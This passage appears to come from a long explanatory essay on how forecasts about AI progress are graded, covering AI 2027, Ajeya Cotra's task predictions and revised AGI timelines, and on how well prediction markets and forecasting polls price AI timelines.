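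ForecastBench, which tests both people and AI systems, has 500 questions in each round, half of them from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *The copier line*, an analysis of those market questions, finds only three entrants with results that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Even that overstates the evidence, because in a large field about one in twenty unskilled entrants will pass such a test anyway. Two of the three results deserve more trust because other people had singled out those entrants beforehand.

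A single win in a forecasting contest is weak evidence of skill, because someone would win even if all the entrants were equally skilled. Repeated high finishes are much harder to achieve by luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford came first of 2,975 people in a forecasting contest and regularly finishes in the top 20 or so. If everyone had equal skill, he would finish in the top 20 about once in every 150 contests of that size.

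### What forecasters expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would progress in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, compared their median forecasts with the results. Most of the forecasters with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Half of all forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

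| Measure | Around the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
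| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, and revenue was the largest miss. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure for revenue, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

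Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI determined the outcomes itself because it set the ratings.

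Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, came third out of 421. She admits on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion, and that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. Her rank shows that most others did worse, but it doesn't mean her forecasts were close.

### Grading *AI 2027*

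*AI 2027* describes one path to superhuman AI without giving a probability for each step, so it can't be graded with a scoring rule. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, instead compared the scenario's measurable predictions for the end of 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. It also reviewed the scenario's descriptive claims one by one.

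The scenario placed some events at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take 51 months and come in mid-2029. One reader cited the project's revised range for the full automation of coding as late 2027 to mid-2029. But the pace may not stay constant. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so a smaller speed-up early on could delay later events by more than the average suggests.

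*AI 2027* did worst on its estimate of how much AI was speeding up work. In a METR trial summarised by the AI Prophecy Index (2025), AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower, although they believed they had become about 20% faster. The trial came out after *AI 2027*, so the scenario had started from too high an estimate. By late 2025, the AI Futures Project thought AI was speeding up work about as much as the project had assumed for the start of the year. It believes the comparison hardly reflects the real progress made in between, and says the grade is therefore arguably too harsh.

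Readers found other grades too generous. One pointed out that Agent-1, a fictional AI in the scenario, seemed from the project's own graph to need 80% reliability on tasks that take a person between a week and a month. No such model existed, yet the project counted claims about Agent-1 as mostly correct. Another gave a B or B− to the claim that companies would update models "frequently", since nobody had said how often. A third objected to the project using raised safety levels at OpenAI and Anthropic as grounds for marking bioweapon risk as on track. Anthropic had only said that it couldn't rule out needing the higher level, which is a precaution rather than a measurement.

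A reader also posted ChatGPT's estimate that the pace had reached 70% by March 2026, with a range of 60% to 80%. Across that range, the end-2027 event would come between September 2028 and November 2029. A single pace figure depends heavily on which measures it includes. Revenue, for example, had grown faster than the scenario predicted.

### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she graded them as of 13 August.

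| Area | Task at 80% | In August | Task at 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story | Close | A short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
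| Designing games | A simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | A ten-hour text game as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But in August it was still too early to count any task as failed, though a task could already count as done.

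Cotra's score depends heavily on whether the mathematics paper counts. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open research questions, but several people told her that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She leaned towards counting the prediction as beaten "in spirit". If AI manages all five 80% tasks by December and none of the other hard ones, her average Brier score will be 0.10 if the paper counts and 0.04 if it doesn't. The final tally won't show much about her calibration either. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who used these probabilities would call all ten questions correctly 11% of the time and six or fewer 12% of the time.

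Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the checking. They disagreed about the birthday party, and Fable at first thought the video task was done. When Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. The wording of another task had changed between January, when the text on the Effective Altruism Forum said the AI had to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, and August, when the text described a top player with 50 hours' practice. AI fell well short of both standards, but the change could have affected the grade if the result had been closer.

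### Who keeps the record

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions and never edits them after publication. Of the 69 settled predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. For 2025 alone, it counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is a score of 20% counting only full hits, or 45% with half a point for each partial hit. The report rightly argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions concern unusual events, but it doesn't give probabilities for them. Getting 33 hits out of 69 is excellent if such events normally happen one time in five, but ordinary if they happen half the time.

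Outside ledgers can cover people who would never grade themselves. For each claim, AI Forecast Ledger publishes a written test, links to archived evidence and has two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdict. Its judgements are therefore easy to inspect, and some are odd. By September 2026, the only forecast it had marked correct was that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. It credits this to Yudkowsky, although he gave it a probability of just over 16%, which would earn a poor Brier score of about 0.7.

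In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger counts this among its four misses because the number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure how well machines read scans.

The AI Prophecy Index follows 56 predictions by Cotra, the researcher Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by about 2027. AI helps write its verdicts. The index confirms Aschenbrenner's prediction that big technology companies would earn over $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, because the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together took in more than $270 billion, but much of that money pays for ordinary storage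 and computing. The index also confirms a statement that no major laboratory has promised a set share of its resources to safety work during a critical period, but that statement described the present and was not a forecast.

Its hit rate covers only claims it considers specific enough to settle, so someone with five precise claims that came true and 17 too vague to check would have a perfect record. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecaster who is almost certain that within five years "the entire world will be rattled to its foundation", which almost any eventful five years could satisfy. Guive Assadi made a forecast that can be scored against him, giving less than a 30% chance that US unemployment will stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years.

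Calibration Ledger, de Vries's project, doesn't score sources without verifiable timestamps or rank forecasters across different subjects. Rules this strict would exclude most of the people the public hears from. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* instead proposes a site where anyone can submit a prediction that an expert made in an interview or podcast, for moderators to check. The site would cover influential people who avoid forecasting sites, but someone would have to turn their loose remarks into testable claims, as AI Forecast Ledger did with Hinton's. One safeguard is to state beforehand what would change a verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does when grading Aschenbrenner's essay. The scorecard rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

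### Moving the date

In December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic gave a median of 2027 for AI that could do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024). In November 2025 he told a reader that his median was now closer to 2030, and on 12 February 2026 he added a note to the top of the post moving it to the end of 2029. He wrote that his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish" and that AI progress had affected the world less than he expected.

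The record supports his first reason. He had predicted about 85% on SWE-bench and 1.1 on RE-Bench by June 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best SWE-bench score was still 80.9% at the end of the year, while RE-Bench had reached 1.13.

A forecaster's median can also move later without any change of mind. Ana, the invented forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, has a median of early 2032. If 2028 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median moves to the end of 2035, because she can rule out every date through 2028. This effect explains little of Jurkovic's two-year move, since someone with a 2027 median would have given AGI only a small chance of arriving in 2025.

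The probability of AGI by a fixed date is a better test of honest updating. If Ben says 60% for the end of 2028 but expects to lower it to 40% next year, he should say 40% now. New evidence may move his estimate either way, but he shouldn't be able to predict which. If someone always lowers their estimate shortly before each deadline, their initial estimates were probably too high.

A forecaster can avoid a loss by revising a forecast if the new one replaces the old one in the record. Suppose Ben says 60% for 23 months and drops to 5% in the last month before a deadline that passes without AGI. He gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0025 if only his last forecast counts, but about 0.35 if his scores are averaged over the two years. Jurkovic left his original post in place beneath his note, so anyone can hold him to both dates.

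Jurkovic would have found a bet harder to revise. In December 2024, Vasco Grilo offered him one on whether superintelligent AI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by mid-2029, which was Jurkovic's median at the time. Jurkovic declined, partly because he wasn't sure that money or agreements would survive superintelligence. He now doesn't expect even AGI until the end of 2029, so had he accepted, he would probably expect to lose.

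### A median is not enough

With his new median, Jurkovic could be giving AGI either a 10% or a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A fuller forecast gives a probability for each of several dates, so a grader can calculate a Brier score for each date and average the scores.

If AGI arrives in mid-2029, Ben's median of August 2028 is off by less than a year, while Ana's is off by nearly three. But their scores on the probabilities they gave for the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2035 are almost tied, at 0.127 for Ben and 0.131 for Ana. Ben gains on the later dates but loses ground for having given 60% for 2028. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2035, he does much worse, scoring 0.527 to her 0.181. The four questions aren't independent, because a single arrival date decides them all.

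Cotra publishes ranges as well as medians. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, her median is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. In August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion. With the $65 billion that Reuters had reported for Anthropic, the total was already about $105 billion. Her median will probably be too low again, but her range covers much higher figures.

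She did less well at forecasting the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In January her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, according to the AI Prophecy Index, she expected over 100 hours. One such jump could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose median often jumps past her own 80th percentile within two months is publishing ranges that are too narrow.

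### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Forecasting gets harder with distance. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting contests, predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Most predicted dates for AGI are much further away than 300 days. We also don't know how well forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats this as an open problem even for the AI systems that now match the best humans on ordinary questions.

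In Epoch AI's survey, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups scored about the same for 2025. The group with longer timelines did very slightly better, but that could easily be luck. A year of good benchmark forecasts therefore gives little reason to prefer one forecaster's AGI date to another's.

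People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about AGI by decades. When Epoch AI wrote its example, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median of around 2031. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to how far they think benchmark scores measure progress towards replacing human workers. Cotra says she picked her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. She therefore doesn't automatically raise her odds of more extreme events when AI completes them early.

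Forecasts of the extreme events themselves take too long to grade. Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. If a sceptic had said 1% and it didn't happen, a reader who had trusted the two equally should raise their trust in the sceptic only from 50% to 52%.

Forecasts of how much AI speeds up real research would be more useful, because Lifland and Erdil should disagree about them well before AGI arrives. Scoring these forecasts would require a reliable way to measure the speed-up, which the AI Futures Project did not have when it graded its own forecast.

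## Prediction markets compared

Forecasters on a prediction market have to stake money on their probabilities, whereas anyone can publish a forecast for free. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If Ben offers 60 cents for a "yes" on AGI by the end of 2028 and Carl offers 40 cents for a "no", the exchange matches them, holds the dollar and gives it to the winner.

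*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes the order book that the two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, both use. An offer to buy "yes" at 60 cents automatically appears as an offer to sell "no" at 40 cents. Often, though, the highest price a buyer offers is below the lowest price a seller will accept. If the best offer for "yes" is 55 cents and the cheapest seller wants 65, Kalshi shows the price of the last trade, which may be days old. Polymarket shows the midpoint, 60 cents, though nobody has agreed to trade at that price.

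### What a price of 20 cents means

Someone who pays 20 cents for a "yes" contract risks 20 cents to gain 80, so by the usual break-even formula they should think the event is at least 20% likely. But the market price also depends on how much each trader stakes, so the same opinions can produce different prices. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and eighty of them give the event a 5% chance while twenty give it 25%. Their average estimate is 9%. If they all stake everything on the side they think is profitable, the price settles at 20 cents, because the twenty can then buy 10,000 "yes" contracts with their $2,000 and the eighty can buy the 10,000 matching "no" contracts with their $8,000. If the traders are more cautious, and stake more the further the price is from their own estimate, it can settle at 9 cents.

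*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) sets out the theory behind both results. When traders are cautious, the price exactly equals their average belief if halving a trader's wealth would always hurt him as much as doubling it would please him. Many economists therefore read a price as a rough average of traders' beliefs, with richer traders counting for more.

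Prediction markets can price the same event differently at the same time, even when it is heavily publicised. The Microsoft researchers Rothschild and Pennock describe a contract on Mitt Romney beating Barack Obama that cost 19.6 cents on the exchange Betfair and 29.8 cents on Intrade. A trader could have bought on Betfair, sold on Intrade and kept the 10.2-cent difference, minus fees, whoever won. At least one of the two prices was more than five percentage points away from the true probability.

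### What a market adds to a bet

On a prediction market, Remmelt could have sold his side of the AI-crash bet when he lowered his estimate. Ana, who gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2028, might buy "yes" shares at 20 cents and see the price rise to 35 cents after an impressive new model comes out. If she still believes 30%, she should sell for a 75% profit, which she keeps whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2028.

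She also doesn't need to find an opponent or trust him to pay. The exchange already holds both stakes, so on an exchange Grilo wouldn't have had to worry about whether Colbourn would hand over €20,000. But she has to accept the contract's wording as the exchange wrote it.

The main advantage of a market for onlookers is that its price keeps changing. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on AI milestones gave the public a set of odds in April 2022 and two concessions in 2023. A market on the same terms would also have shown how much traders changed their minds when Google announced Minerva and when OpenAI released GPT-4.

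Most traders are anonymous to the public, though the exchange may know who they are. Kalshi, for example, requires a customer's Social Security number before it will pay more than $10 a year in interest. Anonymity removes one problem with public bets, because a trader the public can't identify gets no publicity from his position. For the same reason, a long record of profits under a pseudonym would be good evidence of skill. But nobody can learn from the price what Musk or Marcus believes, and a trader can't know whether the seller works at OpenAI.

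### Waiting four years for a dollar

Suppose everybody agrees that an event has a 5% chance of happening within four years, and that savings earn 4% a year. A "no" contract will then pay 95 cents on average, but a dollar in four years is worth only 1/1.04⁴, or about 85 cents, today. The "no" is therefore worth

0.95 / 1.04⁴ = $0.81

If "yes" trades at 15 cents, "no" costs 85 cents and is a worse investment than a savings account. Even if every trader knew that the price of "yes" was three times too high, they would have no reason to correct it. The price would have to rise above 19 cents before buying "no" became the better investment.

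Page and Clemen work this out for any price p of "yes". If a dollar of savings grows to D dollars by the end (here 1.17), a trader whose own probability is q should buy "yes" if q is above pD and "no" if q is below 1 − (1 − p)D. If q falls between the two, he should stay out.

| Price of "yes" | Buy "yes" if you believe | Buy "no" if you believe |
|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | more than 23.4% | less than 6.4% |
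| 50¢ | more than 58.5% | less than 41.5% |
| 80¢ | more than 93.6% | less than 76.6% |

When prices are near the top or bottom of the range, the side that has to lock up more money needs a larger gap between belief and price before it will trade. At 80 cents, someone who believes the probability is 90% won't buy, while someone who believes it is 75% will bet against the event. The side that locks up more money therefore loses more of its traders, which pulls prices towards 50 cents.

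Selling early can help. A trader who buys "no" at 85 cents and sells it at 92 six months later has made 8% in half a year. But he needs other people to correct the price soon, and they have to weigh the same returns as he does.

A low price on AGI arriving within a few years may still be too high, because traders don't want to wait to profit from betting against it. It may also be too low, because believers who expect money to lose its value won't pay much for a "yes". Nobody can tell from the price alone how large either error is.

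### The evidence from Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 Intrade markets, mostly on sport and politics, with 512,612 transactions. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, so both prices were too close to 50 cents. In the political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The error was larger when a contract had more than 100 days left.

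Many of the half a million transactions concerned the same event or related events, so they provide less evidence than half a million independent transactions would. For example, if George W. Bush did well in 2004, he was likely to win both Florida and Virginia. Page and Clemen grouped linked markets together, which left 597 groups, and calculated their margins of error from those.

They also checked whether a trader could have made money from the bias. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. The whole profit disappears for someone who discounts future money at 25% a year. That rate is high, but a trader who could otherwise use the same cash for a series of short bets may well apply it.

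The average market lasted 205 days, and the longest lasted less than two years. Page and Clemen warn that a market on an event a year or more away will have either no price or a biased one, but this warning rests more on their model than on their data. The model isn't quite right, because it implies that at 5% interest nobody would pay more than 95 cents for a $1 contract with a year to run, and people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suspect that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence what others thought.

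### Interest on open positions

The obvious fix is to pay interest on locked-up money. Intrade did so for balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024. It has since cut the rate to 3.5%, which it pays only to American customers with an average balance of at least $250. In early 2026 Polymarket was paying 4%, with the stated aim of keeping long-term prices accurate, but only on 13 listed events. These concerned elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none were about AI.

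These payments are too recent to judge from completed long contracts, so Maresca simulated a market. Ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 each got $10,000 and a noisy private clue about an event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and put any leftover cash into shares or a safe account. The event was either four days or two years away, and positions earned either 4% interest or none. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

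| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between best buying and selling prices | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |

Before rounding, the longer wait added 0.72 points to the error, and interest removed 83% of that. The effect on participation was far larger, and Maresca thinks it may be the more useful result because a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate.

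The added error is surprisingly small. An extended version of the standard theory predicted about six points, and Page and Clemen had found between 4.7 and 10.9 on real contracts with more than 100 days left. It is doubtful that the Intrade figures partly reflect uncertainty about distant events, as Maresca suggests. Traders who know little should set vaguer prices, but if they were calibrated, the contracts they priced at 20 cents would still pay off 20% of the time. A more likely reason for the difference is that the models traded only to increase their final wealth, as instructed, and had no preference for gambling. Maresca had also dropped the most cautious kind of trader after a pilot because it hardly used the market, so the 62% participation rate applies to traders who were willing to take risks.

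How much interest helps depends on what else a trader could do with the money. In the earlier example of an event with a 5% chance in four years, someone with a 4% savings account should bet against it only if "yes" costs more than 19 cents when the exchange pays no interest. If the exchange pays 3.5% and the price doesn't change, that threshold falls to about 7 cents. For someone who expects 10% a year from shares, it falls only from 35 cents to 28. Both exchanges calculate interest on a position's current value, so a trader who pays $500 for contracts that fall to $250 earns interest on $250.

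A 2026 study of Kalshi by the economist Whelan, Constantin Bürgi and Wanying Deng, listed in Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, found that buyers of cheap contracts made big losses. Low prices on Kalshi have evidently been too high, as they were on Intrade. This doesn't necessarily mean that interest has failed to correct prices, since it makes almost no difference to contracts that last a few days.

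### Does the money have to be real?

Manifold's traders can't cash out, so in theory they have less reason to be careful than people betting real money. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) tested this by comparing prices on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money, at noon on match day for 208 American football games in autumn 2003. Favourites had an average price of 65.1 on TradeSports and won 65.9% of the time. On NewsFutures, their average price was 65.6 and they won 66.8% of the time. The average gap between price and result, on a scale of 0 to 1, was nearly the same, at 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money.

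Servan-Schreiber and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference between real-money and play-money markets, since their margin of error was about plus or minus three points. They think two effects may cancel out: real money gives people a better reason to do research, but it also lets rich traders move the price whether or not they know anything. On NewsFutures, which used play money, traders could become rich only by predicting well, and some had built up 20,000 times the starting allowance. The play money did have some value, because the richest traders could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.

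Football is nearly ideal for play-money markets because games come every week, newspapers cover them heavily, and nobody has to tie up a stake for long. On slower questions, play-money traders lose out by waiting too, since they could use the same currency on questions that close next week. Manifold's prices for 2029 on deBoer's seventeen conditions hardly moved for over a month.

### Asking people instead

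Metaculus has no trading. Its forecasters enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site combines their answers and later grades each person using a scoring rule. Researchers call this a prediction poll. Forecasters don't lock up any money, so a forecast for 2040 costs no more than one for next month.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), the best-known comparison of the two methods, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events over two years. The market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and corrected the average for systematic errors. The advantage of these polls was largest early in long-running questions, when markets should, in theory,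 do worst. The study ranked its traders by earnings, so they too were competing for standing.

*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), a later comparison by the same research group, found that markets and polls performed about equally well. Who took part mattered much more than the method. Small crowds drawn from the top 2% of forecasters beat crowds three times as large, in both markets and polls. When choosing between a market price and a Metaculus median, it therefore helps to know who produced each.

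The tie may owe something to a better kind of market. In an ordinary order book, Ana can't buy unless somebody wants to sell, which is a serious problem on obscure questions. Hanson designed a market in which a computer program always offers to trade. If it has sold y "yes" and n "no" contracts, it sets

price of "yes" = e^(y/k) / (e^(y/k) + e^(n/k))

where k controls how slowly the price moves. With k at 100, the price starts at 50 cents. Buying 100 "yes" contracts costs $62 and pushes it to 73 cents. If the event happens, the buyer makes $38, which is exactly 100 times the improvement in the logarithmic score from replacing a forecast of 50% with one of 73%. The market is in effect a scored forecast that each trader pays to revise. Whoever sponsors it can lose at most $69, which is the fee for getting the forecast.

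Atanasov and colleagues compared Hanson's design with an ordinary order book, using over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. It was more accurate than the order book, especially on questions with few traders. That makes it attractive for AI timelines, where a sponsor may have to pay for a good forecast for 2035.

Prices also leave out some of what traders know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining traders' stated probabilities with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone. A trader who believes the probability is 30% may not bother to trade at 28 cents, but can still report that belief when asked.

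### AI contracts in 2026

The best-known real-money contract on AGI depends on what OpenAI announces. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the terms of Kalshi's version, which pays if the company announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029. A "yes" bet would therefore win if OpenAI claimed AGI under a loose definition, but lose if Anthropic built AGI and OpenAI didn't.

Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI has a 25% chance of building AGI in time. He gives it an 80% chance of announcing AGI if it succeeds and a 20% chance of claiming AGI if it doesn't. His probability of an announcement is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35%, and 15 of those 35 points come from cases where OpenAI claims AGI without having built it. This probably partly explains why, in early 2026, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI alone a better chance by 2030 than Metaculus' forecasters seemed to give the whole world.

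On 3 April 2026, Kalshi's contracts stood at 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Together, these prices imply roughly an 11% chance of an announcement in 2027, an 18% chance in 2028 or 2029, and a 56% chance that it comes after 2029 or never. The implied median date was therefore after 2029.

Polymarket's contract on the same announcement before 2027 stood at 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. A trader who was sure OpenAI would make no such announcement could have bought "no" at 88 cents and expected a 13.6% return in seven months. The wait for the payout can't explain why "no" was priced so low. Even if the stake earned no interest, a trader who gave an announcement a 5% chance and could earn 4% a year elsewhere should have bought "no" whenever "yes" was above 7 cents.

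Part of the answer is that the market was too small to interest a professional. People had traded only $78,000 of the contract in total. A correct $5,000 bet would have made about $680, and placing it might have moved the price against the buyer.

He would also have had to worry about how the contract would be resolved. ClearMarket, which grades the wording of contracts, gave this one a C because it relies on news reports and has no rule for conflicting ones. Polymarket settles it through UMA, a system in which an approved user proposes a result, which stands unless somebody disputes it. Greg Brockman has already said that OpenAI is "basically 70 to 80% there". If he later said it was "basically there", some outlets would report that OpenAI had announced AGI and others wouldn't.

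Traders prefer questions that close soon. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*, reports $342,392 of trading within 24 hours in Polymarket's contracts on that model's release date, more than four times the AGI contract's total. Some of that trading was probably people buying winning contracts after the release for a few cents less than the payout. Exchanges also list contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking on a given day. Their prices show which company traders expect to be ahead next month, and someone who expects AGI by 2028 could agree about that with someone who expects it in 2060.

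Contracts on the rental price of AI chips are a little more relevant to the debate over timelines, because they track demand for computing. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the research firm Allium showing $4.4 million of trading in these contracts on Kalshi up to 27 July and $285,000 on Polymarket. Two days before a contract closed, its price was typically still about 10% away from the final figure. With errors that large two days ahead, these markets aren't much use for forecasting 2030.

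So traders have no liquid contract for betting real money on AGI itself, regardless of who builds it or what they call it. Metaculus does collect forecasts on AGI itself. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts in its list of AGI questions were 23 August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The second question has a stricter definition, which includes assembling a model car, and this explains at least part of the four-year gap. Neither date is a forecast of when a company will announce AGI.

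### Insiders and manipulators

Some people at OpenAI know when the next model will come out. If they trade, the price becomes more accurate, but they may also drive everyone else away. Suppose Carl offers to buy or sell a release contract at around 50 cents, and one customer in twenty knows the answer. He loses almost 50 cents on each trade with an insider, so he has to charge everyone a margin of 2.5 cents to break even. If one customer in five is an insider, the margin rises to 10 cents. Ordinary traders then leave, insiders make up more of those who remain, and Carl has to raise the margin again. Whelan reports that in a realistic model of sports betting, even a very small fraction of insiders makes the market collapse.

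A bet on an announcement of AGI is in principle more open to manipulation, because people inside OpenAI could help decide whether and when the announcement happens. But a $78,000 market is too small to be worth staging one for. If the market grew large enough for its price to be informative, insiders would also have more to gain from manipulating it.

Outsiders may also want to move the price, for instance to make AGI look closer than most traders think. Page and Clemen review mixed evidence on whether this works. In some experiments other traders corrected the price, and in one model a manipulator even improved accuracy by giving well-informed people a chance to profit. But one team reported manipulating the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange known for its election forecasts. Maresca cites newer work by Rasooly and Rozzi, in which manipulated prices could stay wrong for a long time and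 thinly traded markets were the easiest targets. A few thousand dollars would probably shift the price of Polymarket's AGI contract for a while.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees exchanges such as Kalshi. On 25 February 2026, its staff issued an advisory on enforcement over event contracts (cited in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, 2026). Later that year, the staff addressed the rewards that exchanges offer for trading. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the staff expect exchanges to look for customers who collect these rewards by trading with themselves or arranging trades in advance. Such trades inflate volume without adding information, which is another reason to be careful with figures like the $342,392.

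The table compares the four methods as they apply to AI timelines.

| | Public bet | Scored forecast | Play-money market | Real-money market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Cash, a donation or standing, as the two sides agree | Standing | Play money and a place in the rankings | Cash |
| Horizon | Decades, if the bettors trust each other to pay | Any date, but no grade until then | Years, though distant prices go stale | Best for weeks or months, longer if the exchange pays interest |
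| Anonymity | Usually none, since the bettors want an audience | A real name or a lasting pseudonym | Mostly pseudonyms | Hidden from the public, often known to the exchange |
| Resistance to manipulation | Nobody can move the odds afterwards, but a bettor can pay for attention with bad odds | One person can exaggerate, and weighting by past accuracy limits the effect on a group | Weak on questions with few traders | Better when a lot of money trades, weak in small AGI contracts |
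| What an outsider learns | A limit on one person's probability, if the money is worth the same to him either way | The person's stated probability and, in time, how accurate he is | A crowd's rough probability | A crowd's rough probability, distorted by the wait, the wording and what a dollar will be worth |
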